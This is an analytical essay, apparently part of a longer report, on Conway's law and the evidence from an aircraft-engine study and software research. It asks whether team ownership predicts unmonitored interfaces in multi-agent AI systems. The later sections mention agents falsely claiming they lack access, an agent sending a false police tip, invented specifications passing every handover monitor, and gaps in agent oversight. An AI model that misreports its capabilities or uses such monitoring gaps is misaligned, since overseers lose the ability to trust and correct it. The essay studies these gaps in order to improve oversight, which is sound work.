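A boundary between two companies can hide a connection because each company keeps its own records. A boundary between two teams in one company may do the same if the teams don't talk to each other. Engineers and management researchers have studied this for more than fifty years, mostly in manufactured products and ordinary software. Their work contains three claims that are easy to confuse:

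- *Resemblance*: a system's structure resembles that of the organisation that built it.
- *Defects*: a system has more faults where the two structures don't match.
- *Oversight*: nobody watches the interfaces where the two structures don't match.

An organisation chart can help locate unmonitored interfaces only if the oversight claim is true. That claim could be false even where resemblance holds, since a company whose teams match its components perfectly might still monitor none of the connections between them.

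### Conway's argument

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in a magazine article, *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968), that a system's structure resembles that of the organisation that designed it. If two parts of a system are connected, the groups that designed them must have agreed on how, so there is a line of communication between the groups. If the parts aren't connected, the groups had nothing to negotiate, and Conway concludes that there is no line of communication between them. Organisations are therefore "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" they have. This claim became known as *Conway's law*.

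In one of his examples, a research organisation had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate code for a computer to run. Five worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. The article has a few more anecdotes like this but no systematic data.

The weak step in Conway's argument is the claim that the groups "must have" negotiated. Conway admits in a footnote that this may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. If any shared assumption counts, every working connection involves negotiation by definition, and no evidence could refute the law. If only actual communication counts, the law can be tested and may be false, because two teams can work from the same old drawing without speaking.

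Taken literally, the law would also imply that no interface is neglected, because somebody would have discussed every connection. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) restates the argument with an exception. Groups that have never communicated can't have built a working dependency between their components, but a latent dependency may still exist and make the system break down.

### The objection from graph theory

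Conway called his relationship a *homomorphism*, which is a map from one graph to another that preserves connections. Let *f* assign each part of the system to the group that designed it, and let *E*<sub>S</sub> and *E*<sub>O</sub> be the connections in the system and in the organisation. Then a homomorphism requires

$$(x,y)\in E_S \;\Rightarrow\; (f(x),f(y))\in E_O.$$

Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint* that the law, read strictly, fails when one programmer writes a program with two connected parts. Both parts map to her, so the organisation's graph would need a line from her to herself, and Conway's graphs have no such lines. The law therefore excludes complicated programs by a single author, though people write them all the time. The same problem arises when one team designs two connected parts.

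The repair is to let a connection disappear if one group designed both ends:

$$(x,y)\in E_S \;\Rightarrow\; (f(x),f(y))\in E_O \ \text{ or } \ f(x)=f(y).$$

This also allows for hierarchy, which Conway considered important. When an engineer treats several connected parts as one subsystem, the connections inside it must disappear from the graph, which a strict homomorphism doesn't permit. For the opposite case, where several teams build one part, Matsutani and colleagues use an even looser map.

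The weaker version of Conway's law is more realistic, but it rules out less. One person can build a system with any structure, and so can a large enough organisation in which everybody talks to everybody. The law only restricts organisations in which some groups don't talk to each other. It also allows groups to talk even if their parts aren't connected, which Conway's own argument had denied. Matsutani and colleagues have no data, and their correction concerns only how far a system's structure resembles the organisation's. Measurements are needed to find out whether real teams talk about every connection.

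### An aircraft engine and its design teams

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) measures how well communication between teams matched the interfaces between components during the detailed design of the PW4098, a large Pratt & Whitney engine for commercial aircraft. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped these teams by system. Six more teams had no component of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole. This structure gave the company a good chance of getting every team to talk to the right partners, if deliberate organisation can achieve that.

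The researchers filled in two design structure matrices, one for the components and one for the teams responsible for them. For the first, they interviewed experts on the engine's architecture about which components depended on which others to work properly. For example, vibration can pass from the fixed vanes of the low-pressure turbine to its rotating blades, so the blades depend on the vanes. The experts identified 569 such interfaces.

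For the second matrix, the researchers surveyed key members of 57 of the 60 teams. They asked which other teams each team had requested technical information from, how often, and how critical the information was. For the three teams that didn't answer, they assumed communication went both ways. The 54 component teams had 423 significant interactions with one another.

Because each team had exactly one component, the researchers could compare the two matrices cell by cell. The comparison covers 54 × 53 = 2,862 off-diagonal cells, each of which falls into one of four categories.

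| | Interface identified | No interface identified |
|---|---|---|
| Teams communicated | 349 | 74 |
| Teams did not communicate | 220 | 2,219 |

The matrices agree in 90% of the cells, but most of those cells are pairs of components with no interface and no communication. Among the 643 pairs with at least one of the two, the matrices agree on 349, or 54%.

This is still strong evidence that communication resembles the pattern of interfaces. Of the 423 interactions, 349 fell on an interface, compared with about 84 if they had been spread at random (569 × 423 / 2,862). But the strict version of Conway's law would require all 569 interfaces to have matching communication, and 220 of them (39%) had none.

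Each of these 220 is an *unattended interface*, a known technical connection between two components whose responsible teams do not communicate about it. They weren't necessarily all mistakes, because the PW4098 was a modified version of an earlier engine, and some interfaces hadn't changed and needed little discussion. The researchers mention this possibility in their *On-Line Supplement* but don't expect it to change the main effects. In follow-up work on two of the groups, they found that teams still discussed some unchanged interfaces because these were critical or new people had joined.

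A team may also get what it needs through a third team, as when the blade team hears of a change from a neighbouring team that talks to the vane team. The statistical analysis supported this explanation for teams in the same group but not for teams in different groups, which seldom had an intermediary who would happen to hear of a change.

In the 74 pairs in the opposite corner, the teams communicated although the experts had identified no interface between their components. Some teams were dealing with effects that pass through a third component, but many of the 25 such pairs between certain engine systems turned out to have real interfaces that the experts had missed. A table of who talks to whom can reveal unknown interfaces as well as unattended ones. It can't reveal an interface that the experts missed and the teams never discussed, because that pair would be among the 2,219.

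### Group boundaries and the strength of an interface

An unattended interface matters more if the components depend heavily on each other. Sosa and colleagues considered five types of dependency: spatial, structural, material, energy and information. The experts rated each type from −2 to +2 according to how critical it was, with negative numbers for harmful effects such as unwanted vibration. The strength of the interface between components *i* and *j* is the sum of the five ratings *c* without their signs:

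$$s_{ij}=\sum_{d=1}^{5}|c_{dij}|.$$

An interface is strong if the sum is more than 4, and weak if it is from 1 to 4. This rule gives 250 strong interfaces and 319 weak ones. Interfaces with more kinds of dependency tend to score higher, and one with only two counts as weak even if both have the highest possible rating, because 2 + 2 = 4. Some of the weak interfaces may therefore have been vital to the engine.

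Overall, teams communicated about 72% of the strong interfaces and 53% of the weak ones. The boundary between groups made a bigger difference. Communication matched 81% of the 231 interfaces inside a group but only 48% of the 338 that crossed from one group to another. Combining the published percentages and totals gives the number of interfaces with matching communication in each category:

| | Inside one group | Between groups |
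|---|---|---|
| Strong interfaces | 118 of 135 (87%) | 62 of 115 (54%) |
| Weak interfaces | 69 of 96 (72%) | 100 of 223 (45%) |

A weak interface inside a group was more likely to get attention than a strong interface between groups. Of the 220 unattended interfaces, 176 (80%) were between groups, and 53 of those were strong.

The researchers had expected teams to make a special effort for strong interfaces, even across a boundary, but the difference between 54% and 45% was too small to confirm this. Engineers said in later interviews that they had often mistaken strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones, so nobody had planned how to deal with them. A manager who assumed that teams would discuss the important interfaces would have been wrong about nearly half of the strong ones between groups.

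The cells of such a matrix aren't independent, because a talkative team affects its whole row and two teams that talk usually do so in both directions. Sosa and colleagues therefore also used statistical models designed for networks. Surprisingly, after accounting for teams' general tendency to talk within their own group, the association between interfaces and communication was stronger across boundaries than within them.

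The raw counts help explain this. Inside a group, teams communicated in 81% of the pairs with an interface and in about 22% of the pairs without one. Between groups, the shares were 48% and about 2.4%. An interface thus made communication about four times as likely inside a group and about twenty times as likely between groups. Teams in different groups rarely communicated unless their components shared an interface, so their contacts were well targeted but too few. For someone looking for neglected interfaces, the 52% of between-group interfaces where teams didn't communicate matter more than how selective the teams were.

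The type of system may matter too. Six of the engine's systems, which the researchers call *modular*, shared most of their external interfaces with a few neighbouring systems. The other two, which included the engine's external pipes and controls, were connected with nearly everything. Teams communicated about only 36% of the 110 interfaces between modular systems, but 54% of the 228 that involved one of the widely connected systems. The difference became statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for effects that pass through a third component.

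Engineers divide a product into modules so that each team can ignore most of what the others do. A team used to ignoring the others may therefore not notice the few connections that remain between their modules. Colfer and Baldwin similarly warn that dividing a system into modules too early leaves undiscovered dependencies, which can make the whole system fail.

### What the missed interfaces cost

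The engine study also has some evidence on defects. The PW4098 programme set new industry standards for speed and cost but had several major setbacks. Two happened because teams working on different modular systems had overlooked a strong interface between their components. One interface overloaded parts during early tests and damaged them badly, so the company had to redesign the components and rebuild its test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, which nobody discovered until the first engines were in service. Fixing it cost substantially more because by then it affected engines in production.

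The missed weak interfaces usually caused only a small loss of performance or durability. But an engine is expected to last 25 to 30 years, and over that time even small losses can lead to expensive repairs and warranty claims.

These cases show that an unattended interface can do serious damage, but not how much more dangerous it is than an attended one. Two of the 53 strong unattended interfaces between groups, about 4%, caused costly failures. Judging that rate requires knowing how many of the 349 attended interfaces also caused a major setback, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers call for systematic work on which mismatches cost the most.

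Sharing a document didn't solve the problem. Pratt & Whitney required teams to update a Component Requirements Document regularly, partly to encourage contact between groups. In two cases, teams met the written requirements and saw no need to talk. Talking would have revealed that loads could pass between their components in ways the document didn't mention. These loads went unchecked and caused trouble later. A low-pressure turbine team did better by arranging to meet a fan team after realising that a planned fan test would send high loads through the whole engine.

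After the study, the company set up new teams or extended the duties of existing ones to handle critical interfaces between groups in its next engine. One new team dealt with the loads that spread through the engine if a fan blade breaks off. The overlay was evidently useful as a list of connections to check, whether or not it predicts faults.

The study covers one engine at one company, and the researchers don't claim that the percentages apply elsewhere. They also claim only association, not causation. They believe interfaces mostly drive communication, but communication may create some interfaces.

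### A review of 142 studies

The *mirroring hypothesis*, as Colfer and Baldwin call it, is the prediction that ties between people will correspond to the technical dependencies in their work. They reviewed 142 studies that had observed both. Sixty-eight were descriptive and tested the resemblance claim, that the two structures correspond. The other 74 tested whether organisations performed better when the structures corresponded. This is closer to the claim about defects, though good performance can also mean innovation or profit.

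Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the mirroring hypothesis, 22% partially supported it and 8% did not support it. By contrast, 56% of descriptive studies of open collaborative projects did not support the hypothesis. In these projects, such as open-source software, people from many organisations work together without a common employer.

It also doesn't measure the chance that teams will discuss a given interface. A study counts as support for mirroring if ties are more common where there are dependencies. The engine would easily meet that test, with 349 matches against the 84 expected by chance, yet it still had 220 unattended interfaces. Even if every study supported mirroring, many interfaces could still be neglected.

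Whether a study finds mirroring also depends on what it counts as a tie. Colfer and Baldwin accept communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer, partly because conversations are hard to observe and are more likely between people who share a workplace or employer. A study may therefore find mirroring because one company makes two dependent components, even if the engineers responsible have never met. If a shared employer counts as a tie, all 569 of the PW4098's interfaces would have a matching one, since all 54 teams worked on the same project at the same company.

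The reviewers first searched 19 journals and a computing database, then followed references and added studies they already knew. Software accounts for 39 of the studies and car making for 19, while service industries are underrepresented. Journals may also have been more likely to publish studies that found a clear pattern, which would make the 70% figure too high.

Studies have found that mirroring has mixed effects on performance. It saves effort, because people talk mainly to those whose work affects theirs. But a firm organised around its current product can overlook a better design that connects the parts differently. Colfer and Baldwin call this a trap, and recommend that firms in fast-changing industries know about more of the system than they build. Some firms do well by departing from mirroring on purpose, for example by working closely with a supplier on components that depend heavily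 on each other.

Colfer and Baldwin argue that digital tools give people in open projects new ways to coordinate. A programmer can read a stranger's code, see what changed and adjust her own part without sending a message. If they are right, a lack of conversation is weaker evidence of a neglected interface in software than in an engine factory.

Mirroring also doesn't show whether the organisation shapes the product or the product shapes the organisation. Conway thought that communication shapes the design. The sociologist James Thompson argued at about the same time that the work should determine who is grouped with whom. Either would produce the same correlation. The direction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where to look for neglected interfaces, but a manager who hopes to improve a product by reorganising its teams is relying on Conway's version.

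### Faults and delays in software

Researchers can test the defects claim on a larger scale in software, because projects keep records of every change and bug. The best-known study, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili's *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), measured the organisation behind each program file in Windows Vista. Its measures included how many engineers had worked on the file, how many of them had left the company, and the level in the hierarchy of the lowest manager whose staff had made most of the changes. These measures predicted which files would fail after release better than common measures of the code did.

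Wikipedia's *Conway's law* lists this as a supportive case study, but it supports a slightly different claim, that facts about an organisation can help predict defects. The researchers did not compare the connections between files with the communication between engineers, so they could not count mismatches between the two. Organisational facts may predict defects partly because difficult code attracts many engineers and also fails often, in which case a reorganisation wouldn't help much.

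Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of Coordination Requirements*, did compare the two structures. Let *A* be a table showing which engineers changed which files, and *D* a table showing which files depend on which. The product

$$R=A\,D\,A^{\mathsf T}$$

has a positive entry for each pair of engineers whose work is connected through the files. If Ana changes a file that depends on a file Ben changes, *R* shows that Ana needs to coordinate with Ben. The share of required pairs that really did coordinate is called *congruence*. The engine study is the special case in which each team has one component, so *R* is simply the matrix of interfaces and congruence is 349/569, or 61%.

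In the large software project studied, changes took less time when congruence was higher. This supports the idea that mismatches are harmful, though the harm was delay rather than defects. The study also found that the need to coordinate changed quickly and often crossed team boundaries, so a yearly comparison with an organisation chart would miss much of it.

In the most direct test of the defects claim, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues analysed 25 large open-source projects. They found no relationship between how closely communication matched technical dependencies and either the number of bugs or the amount of code rewritten, whatever timing they assumed.

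This result deserves more weight than the two expensive failures at Pratt & Whitney because it comes from a systematic comparison of many projects. But those projects are open-source software, where Colfer and Baldwin found mirroring to be least common and where people can coordinate through the code. Engineers designing an engine can't see a load pass from one component to another until somebody calculates it or a part breaks. The defects claim may therefore hold for engines but not for open-source software, though one engine is too little evidence to be sure about engines.

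### Communication and oversight

None of these studies tests the oversight claim, because none recorded which interfaces somebody was monitoring. Whether teams communicate about an interface does not establish whether anyone monitors it. A test engineer may measure the load between two components every day even though their design teams never speak. Two teams may discuss an interface every week while nobody keeps a record of what passes through it.

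The engine study's overlay excludes the six integration teams, which would matter most for this claim because their job was to check that the engine worked as a whole. They talked to almost every other team, and Sosa and colleagues excluded them because their contacts showed no pattern. That was reasonable in a study of how component teams communicate, but integration teams may have been watching some of the 220 unattended interfaces. The researchers found no significant sign that component teams exchanged information through the integration teams, but this doesn't show what the integration teams themselves were checking.

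The best evidence for the oversight claim is that the company afterwards formally assigned responsibility for critical interfaces between groups, including the ones behind the two expensive failures. This suggests that nobody had clearly been responsible for them before, and an interface without a responsible team is less likely to have a reviewer. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a handful of interfaces, all of which the company noticed because of this study or because something broke.

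A proper test would need a third matrix showing which interfaces somebody monitored. Suppose that 66 of the engine's 220 unattended interfaces (30%) had been unmonitored, compared with 35 of the 349 attended ones (10%). The oversight claim would then be true, since an interface would be three times as likely to be unmonitored if its teams didn't communicate. But a search limited to unattended interfaces would miss the 35 unmonitored interfaces whose teams did communicate, about a third of the total.

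## Does organisational structure predict the gaps in multi-agent AI systems?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether organisational structure predicts these gaps. No study of agent systems seems to have recorded both which team owns each component and which interfaces are monitored.

If organisational structure predicts the gaps, an interface should be more likely to be unmonitored when its two ends belong to different teams. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it is circular.

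### Papers that argue from Conway's law

In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply Conway's law to companies that run agents. A single agent run may involve a business team's workflow, the AI platform team's software, the infrastructure team's machines and data that somebody else governs. They reason that an unclear handoff between these groups can become an unclear dependency in the system. The groups also work at different speeds, since a business team may change an agent's skills within hours while the infrastructure stays the same for years.

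They propose written contracts that state who owns each part and what evidence must cross each boundary. This is sensible advice, but they don't test whether unclear handoffs between people produce unclear dependencies in software. They have designed an experiment but not run it, and it would instead test whether adding skills to a system interferes with adding computing capacity.

*Arbiter* (2026) applies the law to system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives. In the prompt of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the instructions for keeping a to-do list contradict those for saving finished code. The paper concludes that the prompt reads as if separate teams had added to it without testing the parts together. That may be true, but the only evidence about the teams is the prompt, and a single author can write contradictory instructions too.

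### A calculated result about team boundaries

Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, comes closest to a test. Iyer models three types of team: an ordinary software team, a hybrid team in which AI makes recommendations and people approve them, and an "AI-native" team whose agents act on their own. For each, Iyer specifies who owns what, which events raise an alarm, what the team can observe and who can undo a change. Iyer then scores each team on detecting a given failure, containing it and getting it to someone responsible, with 0 to 2 points for each. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

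In one scenario, a team updates its model, and the outputs vary more although their average stays the same. Another team's program treats each output as exact and starts to fail occasionally. Neither team's alarms go off (0 points), someone can reverse the update by hand once they find the cause (1 point), and neither team owns the problem (0 points), so the total is 1 out of 6.

The ordinary and hybrid teams had no scenarios with low coverage, and the AI-native team had five out of 15. The worst-covered scenarios were at the boundary between the AI-native team and a team that used its outputs.

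Iyer says this is a calculation, not an observation of real teams. It assumes that AI-native teams have no named owner for the boundary, the behaviour of tools or the chain of an agent's actions. When Iyer gives those things owners, all five low scores disappear, so the result mostly restates the assumption. The result also depends on leaving out failures that a simpler team can't have. If Iyer includes them, the ordinary team has the most low scores.

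In support of the assumption, three senior engineering managers said they had seen almost all the scenarios or thought them plausible, and Iyer matches each of six types of failure with a public incident. The incident for boundaries is Robodebt, an automated Australian debt-recovery scheme that treated averaged estimates of people's income as their actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. It was a serious boundary failure, but it involved neither agents nor a trained model. One hand-picked incident per type also can't show which type is most common.

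A less prominent but possibly more useful result is that coverage of the boundary scenarios was high when the receiving team's program was built to allow for variation. In Iyer's model, a boundary causes trouble only if the receiving side is built on a wrong assumption about what it receives. A study that recorded only who owned each end of an interface would miss this.

### Agents that the security team didn't know about

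Security companies often claim that business departments set up agents without telling anyone. In *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?*, Shapira (2026), a co-founder of the security vendor Reco, says that business teams deploy agents without waiting for a security review, but offers no data.

A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey with a stated method gives some support. It questioned 418 IT and security professionals in January. 82% said their organisation had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. An unknown agent has unknown interfaces, so this is good evidence that gaps are common. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

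The survey is weaker evidence about who creates the gaps. Respondents said that such agents most often appeared in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by other online software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers (40% each). These categories describe where the agents appeared rather than which department created them, but engineers usually write scripts and developers' workflows. Some of the agents attributed to marketing departments may therefore be ones that engineering departments created and forgot to report.

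Another of the organisation's surveys asked about ownership. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 228 respondents gave these answers about who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can reach:

| Main owner | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Security | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% |
| IT | 19% |
| Identity and access team | 9% |
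| No clear owner | 9% |

Baron describes ownership as fragmented, but the figures show only that it varies between companies. Security could be the undisputed owner in 28% of companies and IT in another 19%, without ownership being fragmented inside any of them. The more relevant finding is that 63% of respondents agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently, which makes the teams' maps hard to combine. In addition, 79% agreed that agents introduce access routes that are hard to monitor.

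The published results don't show whether those who lacked a clear owner found monitoring harder. Even if they did, 9% of 228 is only about 20 organisations. The share also depends heavily on the question. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey about machine identities, 51% reported no clear ownership or accountability. Asked who is responsible after an agent does something unintended, 15% of Baron's respondents were unsure, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*

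Even a better survey of this kind wouldn't show whether organisational structure predicts which interfaces go unmonitored, because it would compare companies rather than individual interfaces. A company with confused ownership might have as many gaps within its teams as between them.

### Incidents at ownership boundaries

Most of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 involved a connection to somebody else's systems. This is partly because companies have more reason to disclose incidents that affect outsiders. If a company's agent reads the wrong internal database, the public will probably never hear about it.

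A more informative question is whether responsibility for watching the connection fell between two groups. In Anthropic's supposedly offline tests, it fell between the company and its evaluation partner. At OpenAI, it fell between the staff who had seen the agents' message board and the leaders who dealt with the July outage.

Other cases don't fit this pattern. Anthropic ran the agent that sent the false police tip and kept the transcripts, yet it took 72 days to notice. The UK AI Security Institute was testing another company's model, yet it published its findings within ten days of the actions. Gaps can therefore occur without an organisational boundary, and a boundary doesn't always cause one, though it may still make one more likely.

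Experiments suggest that agents won't compensate for a missing monitor at a boundary. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or company, had its own documents and logins, and could exchange only messages with the others. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one run, an agent that could fetch web pages said it had no access. The researchers found that such false reports spread because the other agents accept them and nobody tries again.

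All these runs crossed a boundary, so they can't show that boundaries made the agents more trusting. Agents belonging to one team might be equally careless with each other. The study also concerns failures, not whether anyone was monitoring the messages.

### Reasons to expect a stronger or weaker link

Team boundaries should matter more for agents than for engines in one respect. A test engineer can measure a load without either design team's help, but recording an agent's work often requires both teams to cooperate. If marketing owns an agent, payments owns the tool it calls and a platform team owns the log store, all three have to handle trace identifiers correctly, and marketing can't repair a break in the payments team's server. Even a complete log may end up with a team that doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who is accountable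 for each part of such a system, partly so that nobody has to identify a single culprit afterwards.

Conway's argument is about connections that people design, but agents also create connections themselves. Shapira points out that a link between two agents may exist only while a task is running. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on whether the task's wording indicated that the other agent held a missing document. A customer's wording could therefore determine which connection the system uses, regardless of the organisation chart.

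Agents that write software further weaken the link between organisational structure and unmonitored interfaces. If a coding agent adds a database check to hundreds of functions at once, the system gains hundreds of new routes to the database that no two teams have discussed.

Sub-agents created for a single task also complicate the count. The connection between such a sub-agent and its orchestrator counts as internal because the sub-agent formally belongs to the team that runs the orchestrator, even though nobody on that team designed the connection and perhaps nobody knows about it. If many gaps are like this, interfaces within teams will look as neglected as those between teams.

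Organisational structure most likely predicts gaps in the connections that people planned, but does so less well for connections that agents make. This is a guess based on how the systems work, and a study could easily prove it wrong.

### Organisations made of agents

Some papers apply organisational ideas to the agents instead of the people who run them. *The Specification Gap* (2026), an experiment on agents that write code, treats the agents as the "organisation" in Conway's law and a shared specification as their communication. This is a legitimate use of the idea, but it doesn't address whether the structure of the human organisation predicts the gaps. The two structures can differ, since one programmer may run fifty agents, or three departments may share one. A chart of which agents hand work to which is already part of the map of interfaces, so it can't be independent evidence of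 where that map has gaps.

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation of agents by its roles, the model that fills each role, one method of coordination, and a label for each role *r*. The label *ρ*(*r*) is R, A, C or I, meaning that the role is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The software enforces a limit on accountability:

$$|\{r : \rho(r)=A\}| \le 1.$$

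This prevents more than one role from being accountable, but it doesn't ensure that any role is. Even when one role is accountable, an agent fills it, and an agent can't answer to a customer or a regulator. Similarly, *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue" because they divide up work as people do but lack the social foundations of a human organisation.

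Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built an organisation of agents that writes documents. A Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources, because it lacks the function that retrieves them. The boundary between these roles is meant to improve oversight, much as blind review does for academic papers.

Across 474 projects, the Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and judged that 52% contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 24.9 points out of 100 between the first and last drafts. Waites takes the nearly even split of verdicts as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would produce the same split. The rise in ratings is also partly a result of the design, because the system revises a draft until the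 Critic gives it at least 85 points. Waites didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a version without the separation. All the agents used one family of models, and the system wrote the paper about itself under his direction. He presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments, which seems right.

The separation may also be less complete than it looks. The Critic can retrieve feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports, which discuss the sources. Information from the sources could therefore reach the Critic through those reports, although the list of tools doesn't show whether it ever did. One person designed all the roles, so the project provides no evidence about boundaries between human teams.

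In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to giving agents human hierarchies. They argue that a human hierarchy works because its members remember past decisions and resist instructions that contradict them, whereas agents without such memory form a "phantom bureaucracy". In their imagined example, a user makes a vague request and an agent acting as product manager invents a detailed specification. A developer agent builds it, and a testing agent confirms that it works as specified. A monitor on each handover might approve every handover, because each agent did what it was asked.

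This is a good warning against assuming that a tidy chart of agents provides oversight, but it is not a measurement, and the outcome isn't inevitable. In one of Waites's projects, for example, the Composer invented themes for a literature review, and the Corroborator sent the draft back. Wang, Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative in which agents coordinate through signals left in a shared code repository instead of through messages, but this would be harder to map.

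*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that agents did better when they chose their own roles than when a designer assigned them, although the version with almost total freedom scored worst. If roles change with every task, a chart of the agents may be out of date by the next task. A study of gaps should therefore base ownership on the human organisation and map the agents' arrangement as part of the system.

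### A test on the refund system

The invented shop with 14 known interfaces shows how such a test would work. Suppose its platform team owns the orchestrator (O) and the memory store. The payments team owns the refund agent (F), the payment server and the database. The marketing team owns the research agent (R), the mail agent (M), the web search and the email service. The fraud service belongs to another company.

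| | Unmonitored | Monitored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different owners | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Inside one team | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Two thirds of the interfaces between owners are unmonitored, compared with one fifth of those inside a team. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of being unmonitored in the two rows, is

$$\frac{6/3}{1/4}=8.$$

That looks like a strong effect, but 14 interfaces are too few to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test asks how often an equally uneven table would arise if the seven gaps were placed at random. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven interfaces out of 14. In 912 of them the split is at least this uneven in one direction or the other, so

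$$p=\frac{912}{3432}\approx 0.27.$$

The result also depends on how ownership is assigned. If the shop assigned the memory store to marketing, because marketing's agent writes to it, R → memory would become an internal interface and the odds ratio would fall from 8 to about 3.3, with no change to the system itself. An analyst who already knew where the gaps were could easily, without meaning to, choose the assignment that made ownership look important.

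Whether an interface appears on both of the shop's two maps is a simpler and better predictor of gaps here than who owns it. All six interfaces that appear on only one map are unmonitored, compared with one of the eight that appear on both (*p* ≈ 0.005). Ownership adds little to this prediction. The six are unmonitored whoever owns them, and among the eight on both maps, one of the four between owners is unmonitored and none of the four inside a team is.

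In a real system, this could mean that ownership doesn't matter, or that it matters because it makes interfaces hard to map. For example, the call to the fraud service is missing from the code map because the shop doesn't have the payment server's code. In the second case, adjusting for which maps contained an interface could hide a real effect of ownership, so a study should report its results with and without that adjustment.

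Whatever the explanation, the boundaries between owners may still be a useful place to start looking. Checking only the nine interfaces that cross them would find six of the seven gaps, missing R → M.

### A study that could settle the question

To test this, researchers would need many systems, preferably from many companies. They should record who owns each component, using repository records and on-call lists, before anyone looks for gaps. Different people should then map the interfaces and decide which are monitored, without knowing who owns the components. Before counting an interface as monitored, they would have to check that someone reviews its records.

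Ownership alone doesn't show whether two teams talk to each other, so the researchers should also ask each team whom it has consulted about its connections. They could then test whether shared ownership or communication better predicts which interfaces go unmonitored. Two teams with different managers might still monitor an interface well because they talk informally.

The study also needs to include simpler explanations:

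- Age. A new interface may be unmonitored because nobody has got round to it.
- Type. Shared files may go unrecorded whether one team or two teams use them. Tools may be lacking too, since Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, found that none of 22 tools fully covered the collective behaviour of interacting agents. They scored the tools against their own framework.
- Depth. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that monitoring loses context when a supervisor agent plans, its workers act and further agents work below them.
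- Origin. An interface may come from a person's design or from an agent during a task.

A fair test would compare predictions based only on simpler facts, such as shared files and new connections, with predictions that also use ownership. Researchers would run it on systems they hadn't used to build their model. If ownership doesn't improve the predictions, a team short of time should start with the simpler facts instead of the organisation chart.

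Studies of whether organisational structure predicts unmonitored interfaces can include only the interfaces that someone has found. If interfaces between teams are harder to find than those within a team, these studies will underestimate the effect of ownership. Researchers could check for this by planting test connections within and between teams and comparing how many of each are found.

The number of interfaces needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 40% of interfaces between teams are unmonitored and 25% of those inside teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

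$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.40\times0.60+0.25\times0.75)}{(0.40-0.25)^2}\approx 150$$

interfaces in each group, or 300 in total.

This calculation treats interfaces as independent, but they aren't. In the shop, R → database and M → database are both unmonitored, quite possibly because marketing and payments never agreed on who should log marketing's queries. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of interfaces per system and *r* measures how alike interfaces in the same system are. With *m* = 14 and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 2.3, so the study would need 690 interfaces from about 50 systems. It may need fewer, because each system contains both types of interface, which allows some comparison within systems.

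Few companies would show outsiders a list of everything they don't monitor. A large company with 50 agent systems could run the study internally, though its results might apply only to companies that divide their teams similarly.
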